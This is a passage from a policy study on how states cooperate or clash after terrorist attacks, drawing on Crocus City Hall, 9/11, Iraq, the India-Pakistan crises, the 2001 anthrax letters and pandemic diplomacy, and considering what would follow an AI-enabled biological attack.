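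Ukraine denied the accusation, and the United States said there was no evidence for it. Russia has not published convincing proof. Russia arrested the men in a region that borders Ukraine, but Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus and a close ally of Putin, said they had first tried to reach Belarus. Interrogation videos and the injuries the men had when they appeared in court pointed to torture, so anything they said about Ukraine is weak evidence. In 2025, Russian investigators still said the attack had served the interests of Ukraine's leaders.

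France had also offered to cooperate with Russia, because the same branch of the Islamic State had planned attacks in France. When the two countries' defence ministers spoke on 3 April, the Russian minister, Sergei Shoigu, said he hoped the French secret services were not behind the attack.

Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, said that the American warning had been too general to identify the attackers, which could be true even if it named the hall. The 48-hour period in the embassy's warning had also ended almost two weeks before the attack. But Putin's speech shows that he suspected the motives of those warning him. The United States was willing to share intelligence, but suspicion reduced its value. The theory section's calculation about whether an attacked state should share evidence with a rival does not account for this problem.

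### When warnings worked

The United States and Russia had exchanged useful warnings before, sometimes when relations were already bad. The table also includes an American warning to Iran, which faced the same branch of the Islamic State.

| When | Who warned whom | What the warning concerned | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | Russia warned the United States | Tamerlan Tsarnaev, a Boston resident who Russia said had become a radical Islamist | The FBI interviewed him and found no link to terrorism. He and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013, killing three people |
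| December 2017 | The United States warned Russia | A planned Islamic State attack in St Petersburg, including on Kazan Cathedral | The FSB arrested seven suspects, and Putin telephoned Donald Trump to thank him |
| December 2019 | The United States warned Russia | An attack planned in St Petersburg over the New Year holiday | The FSB arrested two suspects, and Putin thanked Trump again |
| Before January 2024 | The United States warned Iran, according to American officials | A planned Islamic State attack | Bombers killed more than 90 people in Kerman |
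| March 2024 | The United States warned Russia | An attack on a large gathering in Moscow | Gunmen attacked Crocus City Hall |

The warnings in 2017 and 2019 came after the United States had imposed sanctions on Russia over Crimea and accused it of interfering in an American election, so bad relations alone do not explain what happened in 2024. One difference is that Russia was by then fighting a country that the United States was arming. Another is that the United States publicized its warning before the attack, during Russia's presidential election campaign, which made it harder for Putin to act on the warning without appearing to confirm that Russia was unsafe. In the earlier cases, the public learned of the warnings only after the arrests, which Putin could present as a success for both governments.

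The Boston case shows that a service can take a rival's warning seriously and still fail to stop an attack. The FBI asked Russia for more information about Tsarnaev and got no answer. Russia disclosed only after the bombing that he had discussed jihad with his mother by telephone. Russia may have been protecting its sources, or may not have thought the call important.

These five cases cannot show how often warnings succeed. Governments rarely reveal successful exchanges, and failures come to light mainly when people die.

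### The Council's statement of September 2026

On 11 September 2026, 25 years after the attacks on the United States, the Security Council adopted a presidential statement on terrorism. All 15 members must accept such a statement, but it is not binding. The Council had adopted similar statements in December 2022 and January 2025.

Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026) summarizes a Security Council statement on terrorists' growing use of new technologies, particularly the internet, and their use of drones against infrastructure and public places. According to the summary, technology can also help governments fight terrorism, and states need to cooperate against its misuse. The summary mentions neither AI nor biological weapons. Prokerala's *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones*, an Indian news-agency story,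 quotes a unanimous "press statement" from the same day that does name AI. The quoted wording doesn't match Xinhua's summary, so it may come from a separate and less formal text.

The Council had already agreed on nearly everything in Xinhua's summary. Its December 2022 statement covered the internet, drones and cooperation on new technologies. In it, the Council also asked its Counter-Terrorism Committee, which monitors Resolution 1373, to consider non-binding principles for dealing with them. The summary lists no duty to report attempted misuse of AI, preserve a company's records or share them with foreign investigators.

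The negotiations were reportedly tense. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a reprint of a UN News report, says that members argued about references to specific groups and the language on technology, but it doesn't say which governments took which side. Unrelated disputes slowed earlier negotiations too, even though the texts had no legal force. India had to revise its 2022 draft five times, partly because Gabon wanted it to mention climate change. Gabon dropped the demand after India agreed to stop opposing another statement that Gabon had proposed. In January 2025, Russia held up a draft over a paragraph on funding African peace operations, which Algeria then removed.

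Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, told the September meeting that condemning terrorism was one of the few things the Council still did unanimously. His Russian counterpart, Vasily Nebenzya, said that the fight against terrorism must not become a hostage of geopolitics, but complained that it was getting harder to exchange information and provide legal assistance, according to *Небензя призвал не делать борьбу с терроризмом заложником геополитики* (2026), by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (РИА Новости). Agreement on terrorism did not make Russia and China more willing to cooperate on keeping weapons from a state. Six days later, they vetoed an American draft to extend the work of experts monitoring sanctions on Iran, as Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports.

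### How long cooperation lasts

Broad political cooperation between the United States and Russia lasted about 18 months, from the September 11 attacks to the invasion of Iraq. Their cooperation on supplies for Afghanistan lasted until 2015 because it served a practical interest that both governments still had. Cooperation between the United States and China is harder to date, but by 2020 the two governments no longer agreed even on whether the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM) existed.

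Of the ways rival powers cooperate against terrorism, joint condemnation has survived best. In September 2024 the members of the UN Security Council condemned an al-Qaida affiliate's attack in Mali, whose government relied on Russian fighters, according to the text reproduced in buildingtrust.si's *Slovenia on the UN Security Council*. Shared UN bodies have also kept working. The Counter-Terrorism Committee's expert staff assessed seven countries in 2025 and were visiting Tajikistan in February 2026, according to the United Nations' *Terrorists’ Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability* (2026). At the Council meeting covered in that report, however, Russia's representative urged the United States to keep terminals for the American satellite internet service Starlink away from terrorists. An American AI model could easily attract the same complaint.

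The United States, at least, has also continued to warn rivals of imminent attacks. A 2015 directive requires US intelligence agencies to warn intended victims of a planned killing, including foreigners, with some exceptions. Governments also have an interest in warning a rival when the same group might attack them next. Police cooperation that depends on courts is weaker. The United States has no extradition treaty with Russia or China, so handing over suspects would require a special political decision even after a very deadly attack.

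After an AI-enabled attack, rivals would probably exchange names and urgent warnings for weeks or months, especially if the Islamic State or al-Qaida was responsible. They would find it harder to share the evidence behind those warnings, particularly if it included an AI company's records of what the attackers had asked. A channel between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents could deliver warnings quickly, but the Crocus City Hall attack shows that a fast warning is of little use if the recipient thinks it is a trick.

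## Military intervention and the blaming of states after terrorist attacks

Less than four weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States went to war with Afghanistan's Taliban government, which had sheltered the attackers, although nobody had shown that it ordered the attacks. Most other governments accepted the war, including Russia's and China's. In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, which had no known part in the attacks, and several close allies opposed the invasion. Whether other states unite behind the use of force or divide over it seems to depend a good deal on the target.

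### How the 2001 attacks led to war in Afghanistan

On 12 September 2001, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1368 in a 42-minute meeting. The full text is in the meeting record, United Nations' *Security Council Condemns, 'in Strongest Terms', Terrorist Attacks on United States* (2001). The Council recognised the right of self-defence and warned that it would hold accountable anyone "aiding, supporting or harbouring" the organisers. It did not name the attackers or authorise the use of force. But because it mentioned self-defence before anyone had established that a state was involved, it implied that an attack by a private group could trigger a right that many lawyers had reserved for attacks by states.

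Russia's ambassador to the UN, Sergey Lavrov, called the September 11 attacks an unprecedented "act of aggression", and China's ambassador called them an open challenge to the whole international community. By 24 September, the Security Council's president, the French ambassador, was saying that the United States had the right to act against terrorists in Afghanistan, according to *UN Resolution Gives U.S. Right to Use Force, Envoy says* (Aita, 2001).

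NATO responded almost as quickly. Article 5 of its founding treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, and the allies invoked it for the first time on the evening of 12 September. Buckley (2006), who then ran defence planning at NATO, recalls that his colleagues wondered whether an airliner counted as a weapon and how the attacks differed from "normal" terrorism such as the IRA's. They settled on two criteria, the scale of an attack and whether it was directed from abroad. Because nobody yet knew who had directed the attacks, the statement applied Article 5 only if they had been directed from abroad. The allies removed this condition on 2 October, after a briefing on the investigation.

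The criterion that an attack be directed from abroad could be a serious obstacle after an AI-enabled attack. An attack by a country's own citizens using a model they had downloaded at home would not meet it, however many people died. The allies could still decide otherwise, and Buckley notes that their decision would be conclusive.

Article 5 also requires less of allies than is often assumed. In 2001, some allies asked for assurances that each could judge for itself what help was necessary, and that NATO would not act collectively without a further decision. NATO's legal adviser confirmed both points. According to NATO's *Collective defence*, the allies then agreed on eight measures of support. They sent seven radar aircraft to patrol American skies, and ships to watch for terrorists in the eastern Mediterranean. The United States fought in Afghanistan mostly with partners it chose itself.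 Buckley remembers Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, telling the allies that the mission determines the coalition, a principle Buckley considers a fundamental misjudgement.

In his *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress* on 20 September, Bush (2001) demanded that the Taliban hand over al-Qaida's leaders, close its training camps and let Americans inspect them. He ruled out negotiation and said that the Taliban would hand over the terrorists or "share in their fate". The Taliban refused the next day (Ross, 2001, *Bush warns Taliban to turn over bin Laden or else*). They could hardly claim not to know that Osama bin Laden was wanted, since the Security Council had demanded his surrender in 1999, after al-Qaida bombed two American embassies in Africa.

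Bush also threatened any nation that "continues to harbor or support terrorism". The word "continues" gave governments with past ties to terrorism a chance to avoid retaliation by changing course. Pakistan, the Taliban's main backer, took that chance and let American forces use its airspace and some of its bases.

American and British forces began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October. In its *Letter dated 7 October 2001 from the Permanent Representative* (2001) to the Security Council, the United States claimed self-defence and cited "clear and compelling information" that al-Qaida had played a central role. It admitted that much was still unknown and said it might also need to act against "other States". The Council's members accepted this with little dispute. Aita (2001), in *UN Security Council Is Still United in the Fight Against Terrorism*, quotes the Council's president as saying that its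 unanimity was "absolutely maintained". Aita wrote for an American government news service, and the members only "took note" of the American and British letters, but no permanent member objected. Only three governments had ever recognised the Taliban, and Russia had been arming the Taliban's opponents.

### How the case for invading Iraq split the coalition

The Bush administration then expanded its view of the threat from al-Qaida to states that might arm it. Real Instituto Elcano's *Global Terrorism and Nuclear Proliferation after 9/11* quotes the administration's claim that the greatest danger was "the nexus of terrorists and weapons of mass destruction". The idea predated the attacks, but it now dominated American debate. It also implicated particular countries, because Washington already listed Iraq, Iran, Libya, Syria and North Korea as sponsors of terrorism.

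Supporters of invading Iraq argued that Saddam Hussein's government had chemical and biological weapons, was seeking nuclear ones, and had ties to al-Qaida, so it could secretly give terrorists a weapon. They reasoned that the threat of retaliation would not deter him if nobody could trace the weapon, so the United States had to disarm Iraq first. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented much of this case to the UN Security Council in February 2003. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of such weapons, and the official commission on the September 11 attacks found no working partnership between Iraq and al-Qaida.

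In November 2002 the UN Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm, but its members then disagreed about whether this allowed an invasion. France, Germany, Russia and China wanted inspections to continue, and the United States, Britain and Spain withdrew a draft resolution that would have supported war. The American and British legal case rested mainly on earlier resolutions about Iraq's weapons, so it did not depend on an Iraqi role in the September 11 attacks. Britain, Australia and Poland sent troops for the invasion, but Turkey's parliament refused to let American ground forces attack through Turkey. Spain sent troops after the invasion. It withdrew them in 2004 under a new government, which took office after bombers killed about 190 people on Madrid's trains.

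The allies had quarrelled over whether Iraq was part of the war against al-Qaida, but they continued to cooperate against al-Qaida itself. In August 2003, a few months after the invasion of Iraq, NATO took command of the international force in Afghanistan, which included French and German soldiers.

A government could make a similar argument about AI by claiming that a hostile state was likely to give terrorists a dangerous pathogen, or an unreleased model that could help them make one, and that nobody could trace the source. The evidence would again be largely secret, and foreign governments that remember Iraq would probably ask to see it.

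### When the law allows force against a group in another country

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, but Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs". The article doesn't specify who must carry out the attack. On the traditional reading, a state can claim self-defence only against another state, so a country attacked by terrorists must show that another state was behind them.

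Tsagourias (2025), in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*, explains how hard it is to attribute a group's attack to a state. The attack counts as the state's own if the group acted on the state's instructions, under its direction or under its "effective control". It can also count if the state later adopts the attack as its own, but congratulating the attackers isn't enough. A second route is the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, which covers a state that sends armed bands abroad or is substantially involved in their attack. Tsagourias finds that Hamas's attack on Israel of 7 October 2023 did not meet the control test for any state. He concludes that such tests leave most victims of non-state attacks "legally paralysed".

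Some governments therefore argue that a victim state may strike a group in another country if that country is unwilling or unable to stop the group. A related claim is that a victim state may target a state that harbours terrorists. *Unwilling or unable test* traces this claim to Israel and the United States in the 1980s, when few other states accepted it. Vladimir Putin made a similar argument in September 2002, when he threatened to attack Chechen fighters in Georgia if its government did not control them.

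It is hard to say how many states accept the test today. Lawfare's list of supporters includes implicit support, so the number depends on interpretation. Mexico (2025), in a position paper for the UN, attributes the test mainly to a few Western states and cites letters from the United States, Germany, Canada, Australia and Turkey. Mexico counts at least 78 invocations of Article 51 since 2021, some of them unrelated to terrorism, and fears that governments are stretching the article. It argues that other states' silence isn't consent, partly because they often never hear of the letters. The Security Council did not discuss ten of the reports it received in 2020, or seven of those from 2021.

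Mexico has repeatedly asked a UN committee to debate the question. The committee works by consensus, and Mexico complains that a minority of states, all of which have relied on the doctrine, have blocked the request. At an informal meeting Mexico arranged in 2021, the 33 participating delegations disagreed widely, and China argued that a state needs the host's consent. In *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors*, Brunnée and Toope conclude that the test has not attracted enough consistent support to change the law.

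Tsagourias rejects both approaches. In his view, a state that suffers an armed attack has the right of self-defence whoever carried it out, and the law excuses incidental violations of the host state's sovereignty. Ruys (2019) likewise sees no fundamental conflict in using self-defence on the territory of a host state that did nothing wrong. But he asks critics of the "unwilling or unable" test what else would balance the victim's interests against the host's, and he treats the test as part of the requirement that force be necessary.

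Suppose five people use an open-weight model to help make a toxin, then use it to kill 600 people in a neighbouring country. Their own government knew nothing of the plot. The table shows when the attacked state could lawfully use force in the attackers' home country.

| What the host does | State control | Unwilling or unable | Tsagourias's view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It arrests the cell | No | No | Only if force is still necessary, which is unlikely |
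| It tries but cannot reach the cell | No | Yes, against the cell | Yes, against the cell |
| It refuses to act | No, unless it adopts the attack as its own | Yes, against the cell | Yes, against the cell |
| Evidence emerges that it sent the cell | Yes, against the host | Yes, against the host | Yes, against the host |

Even where the answer in the table is yes, force must be necessary and proportionate. Self-defence is meant to stop attacks, so if all five attackers died in the release and left no accomplices, the state would have nobody to defend itself against.

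The word "unable" is a problem for an innocent host, because any government that misses a plot was in some sense unable to prevent it. A few people with a laptop and a small laboratory are much harder to notice than a training camp, so on a loose reading almost every country would fail the test. Supporters of the test usually expect the victim to first ask the host to act, unless the request would be pointless or would warn the group. This would protect a cooperative government if the victim is willing to wait for an answer.

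### How often investigators identify the attackers

The case for invading Iraq assumed that a state could arm terrorists without anyone finding out. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press tested this assumption using the Global Terrorism Database. No nuclear terrorist attack had occurred, so they looked at how often investigators had identified the group behind conventional attacks.

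| Attacks | Share attributed to a group |
| --- | --- |
| 0–4 deaths | 40% |
| More than 100 deaths | 73% |
| 10 or more deaths, in the United States or a major ally | 97% (36 of 37) |

The first figure comes from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013). The others also appear in Lieber and Press's summary in *The Sham of All Fears* (2013). Their explanation is that governments search much harder after deadlier attacks. Press adds that telephone intercepts, informants and pressure on other governments have mattered more than forensic science.

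Lieber and Press reason that identifying the group would help identify its sponsor, because a state would give a nuclear weapon only to a group it had trusted for years. Few established groups have state sponsors, most of those have only one or two, and only Pakistan both sponsored terrorism and had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. They conclude that a sponsor could not stay anonymous and would therefore be as reluctant to pass on a weapon as to use it directly. Their International Security policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argues that fear of such a transfer does not justify military action against Iran, and by the same logic it was a poor reason to invade Iraq.

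The 97% figure is based on only 37 attacks. If they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 86%. Critics also note that terrorists might get a weapon without a government's approval. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thinks theft of nuclear material is more likely than a deliberate transfer, and *Article Review 25* (Leah 2013) notes that the supplier could be an individual such as A. Q. Khan. When a reader asked whether a sponsor might escape punishment by blaming a rogue part of its security forces, Press replied that no sane leader would gamble on an enemy's mercy. That seems right for a nuclear bomb, but states have used the same excuse after smaller attacks and suffered little for it.

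These rates probably overstate how often investigators would solve a biological attack. Unlike a bombing, an outbreak may look natural for weeks while witnesses forget details and samples decay. Many countries have laboratories that could make a dangerous agent, so there would be many suspects. The argument about sponsors also depends on the attackers being established groups with known ties, but AI may help new cells with no record carry out attacks.

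Cyber attackers can also mislead investigators by imitating another group's methods. But investigators would still have intercepts, informants and perhaps an AI company's records, and they would search very hard after hundreds of deaths. Any precise figure for either kind of attack would be hard to defend, but the share attributed to a group might still be well above half in a rich country. The database's rates measure only how often a group is named, which is easier than showing who helped it.

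### Why suspicion falls on rivals

*Games Rivals Play* (Findley, Piazza and Young, 2012) offers a reason to take suspicion of rivals seriously. Most earlier statistical work looked only at the country that terrorists came from or the country they attacked. This study looked at both together, in "directed dyads", so attacks by Pakistanis on India are counted separately from attacks by Indians on Pakistan. It included only politically relevant pairs, which usually means neighbours and pairs with at least one major power.

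Findley and colleagues found that rivalry between two states reliably predicted more terrorism from one against the other, and that this held under different definitions of rivalry. They conclude that rivalry explains "a great deal" of the variation between countries, and they give terrorism between Pakistan and India as an example.

An attacked government therefore has some reason to suspect its rival more than other states. But a pattern across many pairs of states doesn't show that the rival sponsored a particular attack. Terrorism may be more common between rivals because they shelter each other's enemies, because their police don't cooperate, or because the same territorial dispute angers both governments and private groups. The attacks may also deepen the rivalry. And a state that would arm gunmen might refuse to help anyone release a contagious disease, which could spread back across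 its border.

### Two crises between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir and have openly had nuclear weapons since 1998. Two attacks that India blamed on groups based in Pakistan led to major military confrontations between the two countries. In December 2001, five gunmen attacked India's Parliament in New Delhi. In April 2025, gunmen killed tourists near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir.

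| | Parliament attack, 2001 | Pahalgam attack, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Victims killed | 9 | 26 |
| India's evidence | Phones on the dead gunmen led police to accomplices. India blamed Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed, two groups based in Pakistan | The Resistance Front claimed the attack, then withdrew the claim. India called it a front for Lashkar-e-Taiba |
| Pakistan's reply | It condemned the attack, denied involvement and offered a joint inquiry, which India refused | It denied involvement and offered to join a neutral inquiry, which India refused |
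| Military steps | India massed at least 500,000 troops and Pakistan at least 300,000 | India fired missiles at nine sites on 7 May. Both sides then used aircraft, drones and missiles, and hit each other's air bases |
| Outside mediation | American and British envoys visited both capitals | American officials telephoned both governments, and Donald Trump announced the ceasefire |
| How it ended | Both sides began withdrawing in October 2002, without a war | Ceasefire on 10 May, after four days |

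The crisis that began in 2001 nearly ended in January 2002, when Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, banned both groups. In May, gunmen killed more than 30 people at an army camp in Kashmir, many of them soldiers' wives and children, and India prepared to attack. The American envoy Richard Armitage then obtained Musharraf's promise to permanently stop militants from crossing into Indian Kashmir. The United States had unusual influence over Pakistan at the time because it was using Pakistani bases for the war in Afghanistan. Even so, nearly 800 Indian soldiers died during the mobilisation, by their government's count, many of them in accidents and while handling mines.

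In 2025, India acted much faster and showed other governments less evidence. It suspended a water-sharing treaty with Pakistan the day after the attack and launched strikes on the country 15 days after the attack, before any court had examined the evidence. The United States did not list the Resistance Front as a terrorist organisation until July, when it described the group as a front for Lashkar-e-Taiba. The listing supports India's view of the group but doesn't prove that Pakistan's government ordered the killings.

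Other states again agreed on little beyond condemning the attack. The Security Council's members denounced the Pahalgam attack within three days, but Pakistan, then a member, boasted of having kept the Resistance Front's name out of the statement. China called the Indian strikes regrettable, and Pakistan fought with Chinese-made aircraft. An Indian general later accused China of giving Pakistan live information on Indian positions, which Pakistan denied. Pakistan thanked Trump for the ceasefire, while India insisted that the two armies had arranged it directly.

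The number of deaths does not explain why India struck in 2025. In 2008, Lashkar-e-Taiba gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai, and India did not attack Pakistan, although it had captured one of the gunmen and had recordings of their handlers. By 2025, India's policy had changed. It had announced raids across the line dividing Kashmir in 2016 and bombed a site inside Pakistan in 2019. Each operation gave it reason to think it could use limited force without starting a nuclear war. The government had also promised to punish such attacks, which would have made it hard to do nothing.

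### Whether states strike the group, its host or a rival

States tend to target the group alone, and not its host state, when the host consents or has lost control of the territory. Islamic State attackers killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015, and a week later the Security Council unanimously called for "all necessary measures" in the areas of Syria and Iraq that the group held. The resolution did not invoke Chapter VII or settle whether states needed Syria's consent, which allowed both Russia and Western states to vote for it. France asked its European Union partners for help instead of invoking NATO's Article 5, and President François Hollande went to Moscow to seek a joint campaign but did not secure one. Russia was bombing at the Syrian government's invitation, while the United States and France wanted that government removed, so the American and Russian air forces agreed on little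 more than how to avoid collisions.

A weak government that hosts a terrorist group becomes a target when it openly refuses to give up the group and has no powerful friends, as happened to the Taliban in 2001. If it cooperates, its enemies have less reason to attack, and its friends have more reason to object if they do. The militants in northeast Nigeria who use chatbots are fighting the Nigerian government, so if they carried out a mass-casualty attack, foreign forces would probably help the government rather than attack it.

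Using force against a nuclear-armed rival is much riskier, and the Indian cases suggest that it becomes likely only when the victim already blames the rival for earlier attacks and thinks it can keep the fighting limited. The United States has no comparable history of terrorist attacks that it blames on China. If an AI-enabled attack were linked to China, the United States would therefore be more likely to respond with sanctions and export controls than with military strikes. If investigators traced an attack in India to Pakistan, India could launch strikes within weeks.

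After a biological attack, a leader under pressure to retaliate might have to choose a target long before investigators had identified the attacker. The United States used force 26 days after the September 11 attacks, and India did so 15 days after the 2025 Pahalgam attack, but the FBI took nearly seven years to name its suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters.

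## How states reacted to earlier biological attacks and epidemics

The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 are the deadliest known biological attack by a non-state actor in modern times, although they killed only five people. They arrived within weeks of the September 11 attacks, when American leaders were already looking for foreign enemies, but the killer was later found to have been employed by the US Army.

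### The letters and the search for a foreign culprit

The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes at least five envelopes of anthrax spores, sent to two senators in Washington and to media organisations in New York and Florida. The notes inside carried the date of the September 11 attacks and the words "Death to America". Five people died, another 17 fell ill, and about 10,000 took antibiotics as a precaution. Spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, and one sorting centre stayed shut for more than three years.

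Al-Qaida and Iraq were obvious suspects. Al-Qaida had tried to start an anthrax programme, and Iraq had admitted in 1995 to making anthrax weapons. In late October, ABC News reported that the spores contained an additive it called a trademark of Iraq's programme. The White House denied this, and tests found no such additive. A retired FBI official later said that White House officials had berated the bureau's director for failing to prove that Osama bin Laden was responsible.

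The US government never formally accused a foreign state of sending the 2001 anthrax letters, although Colin Powell mentioned them at the Security Council in 2003 while making the case for invading Iraq. Investigators were unsure for several years whether a state, a foreign group or an American was responsible. They questioned people on six continents, and several governments let them examine sites abroad. These governments presumably found it easy to help because Washington was not accusing them.

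The anthrax spores mailed in the 2001 attacks belonged to a strain that an American army laboratory had kept since the early 1980s. Investigators suspected Steven Hatfill, who had worked there, and the government later paid him $5.8 million to settle a lawsuit. By then, new genetic tests had linked the spores to a flask that Hatfill had never had access to. Bruce Ivins, the army scientist who looked after the flask, killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone. A 2011 review by the US National Academy of Sciences found that the genetic evidence could not by itself prove where the spores came from, and some of Ivins's colleagues still doubt that he did it.

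Ivins was a non-state actor as Resolution 1540 defines the term, because no state had authorised him, but his spores came from a government laboratory. If they had matched a flask in an Iraqi or Chinese army laboratory, few people in Washington would have believed that an employee had acted alone.

### What the attacks changed and what was already under way

American civilian spending on biodefence rose from several hundred million dollars in 2001 to several billion a year by 2003. Congress tightened the rules for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, and in 2004 it set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs. The anthrax letters only partly explain these measures, because a smallpox exercise had already alarmed officials in June 2001 and September 11 made every kind of terrorism seem likelier. According to Peter Bergen (2026), a writer on terrorism, Vice President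 Dick Cheney began travelling with a full biohazard suit.

The spending increased the number of people who, like the chief suspect, were trained to handle dangerous agents. It also expanded secret work whose purpose other governments might question. A week before September 11, *The New York Times* had revealed that American agencies were running classified biodefence projects which some experts thought came close to breaking the Biological Weapons Convention.

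Governments also cooperated, mostly with friendly states. In November 2001, health ministers from the G7 countries and Mexico agreed in Ottawa to prepare jointly for bioterrorism. Russia was not part of this group, but Presidents Bush and Putin promised in a joint statement that month to work together against the same threat. Medical supplies caused more friction. Canada had no anthrax cases, yet in October its health department ordered about a million antibiotic tablets from a company that didn't hold the patent, and backed down only after the patent holder objected.

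The main decision behind the breakdown at the Biological Weapons Convention in December 2001 came before the attacks. Members had been negotiating a protocol that included declarations and visits to laboratories since 1995. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no amendment could make it acceptable. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' secrets.

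The anthrax letters did not change the Bush administration's opposition to the verification talks. On 1 November 2001, Bush proposed other measures, including national laws against private use of biological weapons and a UN procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks. When the treaty's review conference opened in Geneva later that month, the American under secretary of state John Bolton accused Iraq, Iran, North Korea, Libya and Syria of having or seeking biological weapons. On the last day, 7 December, the United States proposed formally ending the mandate for the verification talks. Its European allies, who had expected to agree on a final text, were furious. The conference suspended its work for a year. When it resumed in November 2002, members settled for annual meetings that could discuss problems but not negotiate rules.

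The 2001 anthrax attacks probably made the United States more willing to publicly name countries it suspected of developing biological weapons, and more interested in criminal laws against such weapons, which UN Security Council Resolution 1540 later required all states to adopt. The United States would have opposed inspections anyway. Supporters of the verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention could have argued that an attacker inside an army laboratory was a good reason for outside visits, but in December 2001 nobody knew that the attacker worked in one.

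### Aum Shinrikyo and the argument over its failure

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic cult, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The cult had earlier tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, but those attempts caused no known deaths.

Other governments treated Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway as a matter for Japan's police, and the Security Council passed no resolution on it. Japan didn't accuse Russia of complicity, even though the cult claimed tens of thousands of followers in Russia and had bought a helicopter there. A Moscow court banned the cult's Russian branch, and in 2000 Russian police arrested followers who were planning bombings in Japan to free its leader. Japan ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention within six months of the attack, and the United States began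 training its cities' emergency services for chemical and biological terrorism.

Bergen thinks officials who knew this history would have been more sceptical after 2001 that al-Qaida could carry out a large attack with such weapons. If a rich cult with trained scientists couldn't do it, the argument goes, poorer groups have little chance. *Possible Is Not Plausible* (Arnold and Mauroni, 2026) also criticises the influence of nightmare scenarios on policy.

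Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, and her co-author Marshall criticized this argument in the online magazine War on the Rocks on 20 November 2026. According to Vladimir Ovchinsky's Russian retelling, *ИИ и биотерроризм*, they say that Aum's head of biology had a scientific education but not in the relevant specialities, and that the cult's secrecy, hierarchy and infighting kept what knowledge it had from the people making decisions. They argue that AI could help a group with both problems, and cite Boko Haram's AI units as an example.

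In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) distinguishes general chatbots from specialised tools for biological design. Marshall and Juelich reply that this distinction is less reassuring than it seems, because chatbots can increasingly operate the specialised tools.

The case against taking reassurance from Aum Shinrikyo's failure is fairly strong, particularly since repeated failure did not discourage the cult, as Bleek concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*. But explaining why one group failed does not show that another would succeed. Boko Haram's documented uses of AI are conventional, and advice does not replace laboratory skill. For relations between states, the dispute matters mostly before an attack, because governments reassured by Aum's failure have less reason to fund controls.

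### Ebola and COVID-19 at the Security Council

Non-state actors have never killed enough people with a disease to test the UN Security Council, but epidemics have tested it. The Council unanimously passed resolutions on Ebola in West Africa in 2014 and on COVID-19 in 2020, each after the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, had declared an international emergency.

| | Ebola, Resolution 2177 | COVID-19, Resolution 2532 |
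| --- | --- | --- |
| WHO declares an emergency | 8 August 2014 | 30 January 2020 |
| Council acts | 18 September 2014, 41 days later | 1 July 2020, 153 days later |
| Recorded deaths by then | About 2,500 | About 500,000 |
| Who led | The United States, with about 130 co-sponsors | France and Tunisia |
| How the Council described the danger | A threat to international peace and security | Likely to endanger international peace and security |
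| What it asked for | Medical help, and an end to travel bans on the affected countries | Ceasefires, and a 90-day pause in fighting so that aid could get through |
| Main dispute | None that delayed the text | Whether to mention the WHO |

The UN Security Council took almost four times as long to adopt a resolution on Covid-19 as it had on Ebola in 2014, although the death toll at adoption was 200 times as high. In March 2020, when China held the Council's presidency, members could not agree on a statement, reportedly because American diplomats wanted it to say that the virus came from China. France and Tunisia then drafted a resolution calling for ceasefires. China wanted the text to support the WHO, while President Donald Trump had stopped paying the agency and accused it of covering up for Beijing. In May the United States rejected a compromise that referred only to specialised health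 agencies. The final text leaves out the WHO but mentions a General Assembly resolution that praises it. The Council adopted the text more than three months after the UN Secretary-General first asked for a global ceasefire, and few armies or rebel groups took much notice of it.

Relations between the great powers were also poor in 2014. Russia had annexed Crimea six months before the vote on Ebola, but it still voted in favour. The United States sent about 3,000 troops to help, China sent military doctors and built a treatment centre in Liberia, and Cuba sent hundreds of medical workers. Hostility between the great powers is therefore not enough to explain the delay in 2020. A better explanation for the difference is that nobody suspected a great power of causing or hiding the Ebola epidemic.

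China and the United States blamed each other for COVID-19. In March 2020 a spokesman for China's foreign ministry suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and Trump called it the "Chinese virus". By May Trump and his secretary of state were saying they had seen evidence that it came from a Wuhan laboratory. Australia called for an independent inquiry in April, and the next month China put tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley. The official reason was unfair pricing, but other governments will have noticed that asking for an investigation can lead to retaliation.

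States also restricted trade in medical supplies. According to the World Trade Organization, 80 countries and customs territories had banned or limited exports of masks, medicines or other medical goods by late April 2020. These restrictions affected allies as well as rivals, which fits the theory that states put their own defence first. The WHO's members did not adopt a binding pandemic treaty until May 2025, more than five years after the COVID-19 emergency began, and they left an annex on sharing pathogen samples for later. China supported the treaty, Russia abstained, and the United States was withdrawing from the organisation.

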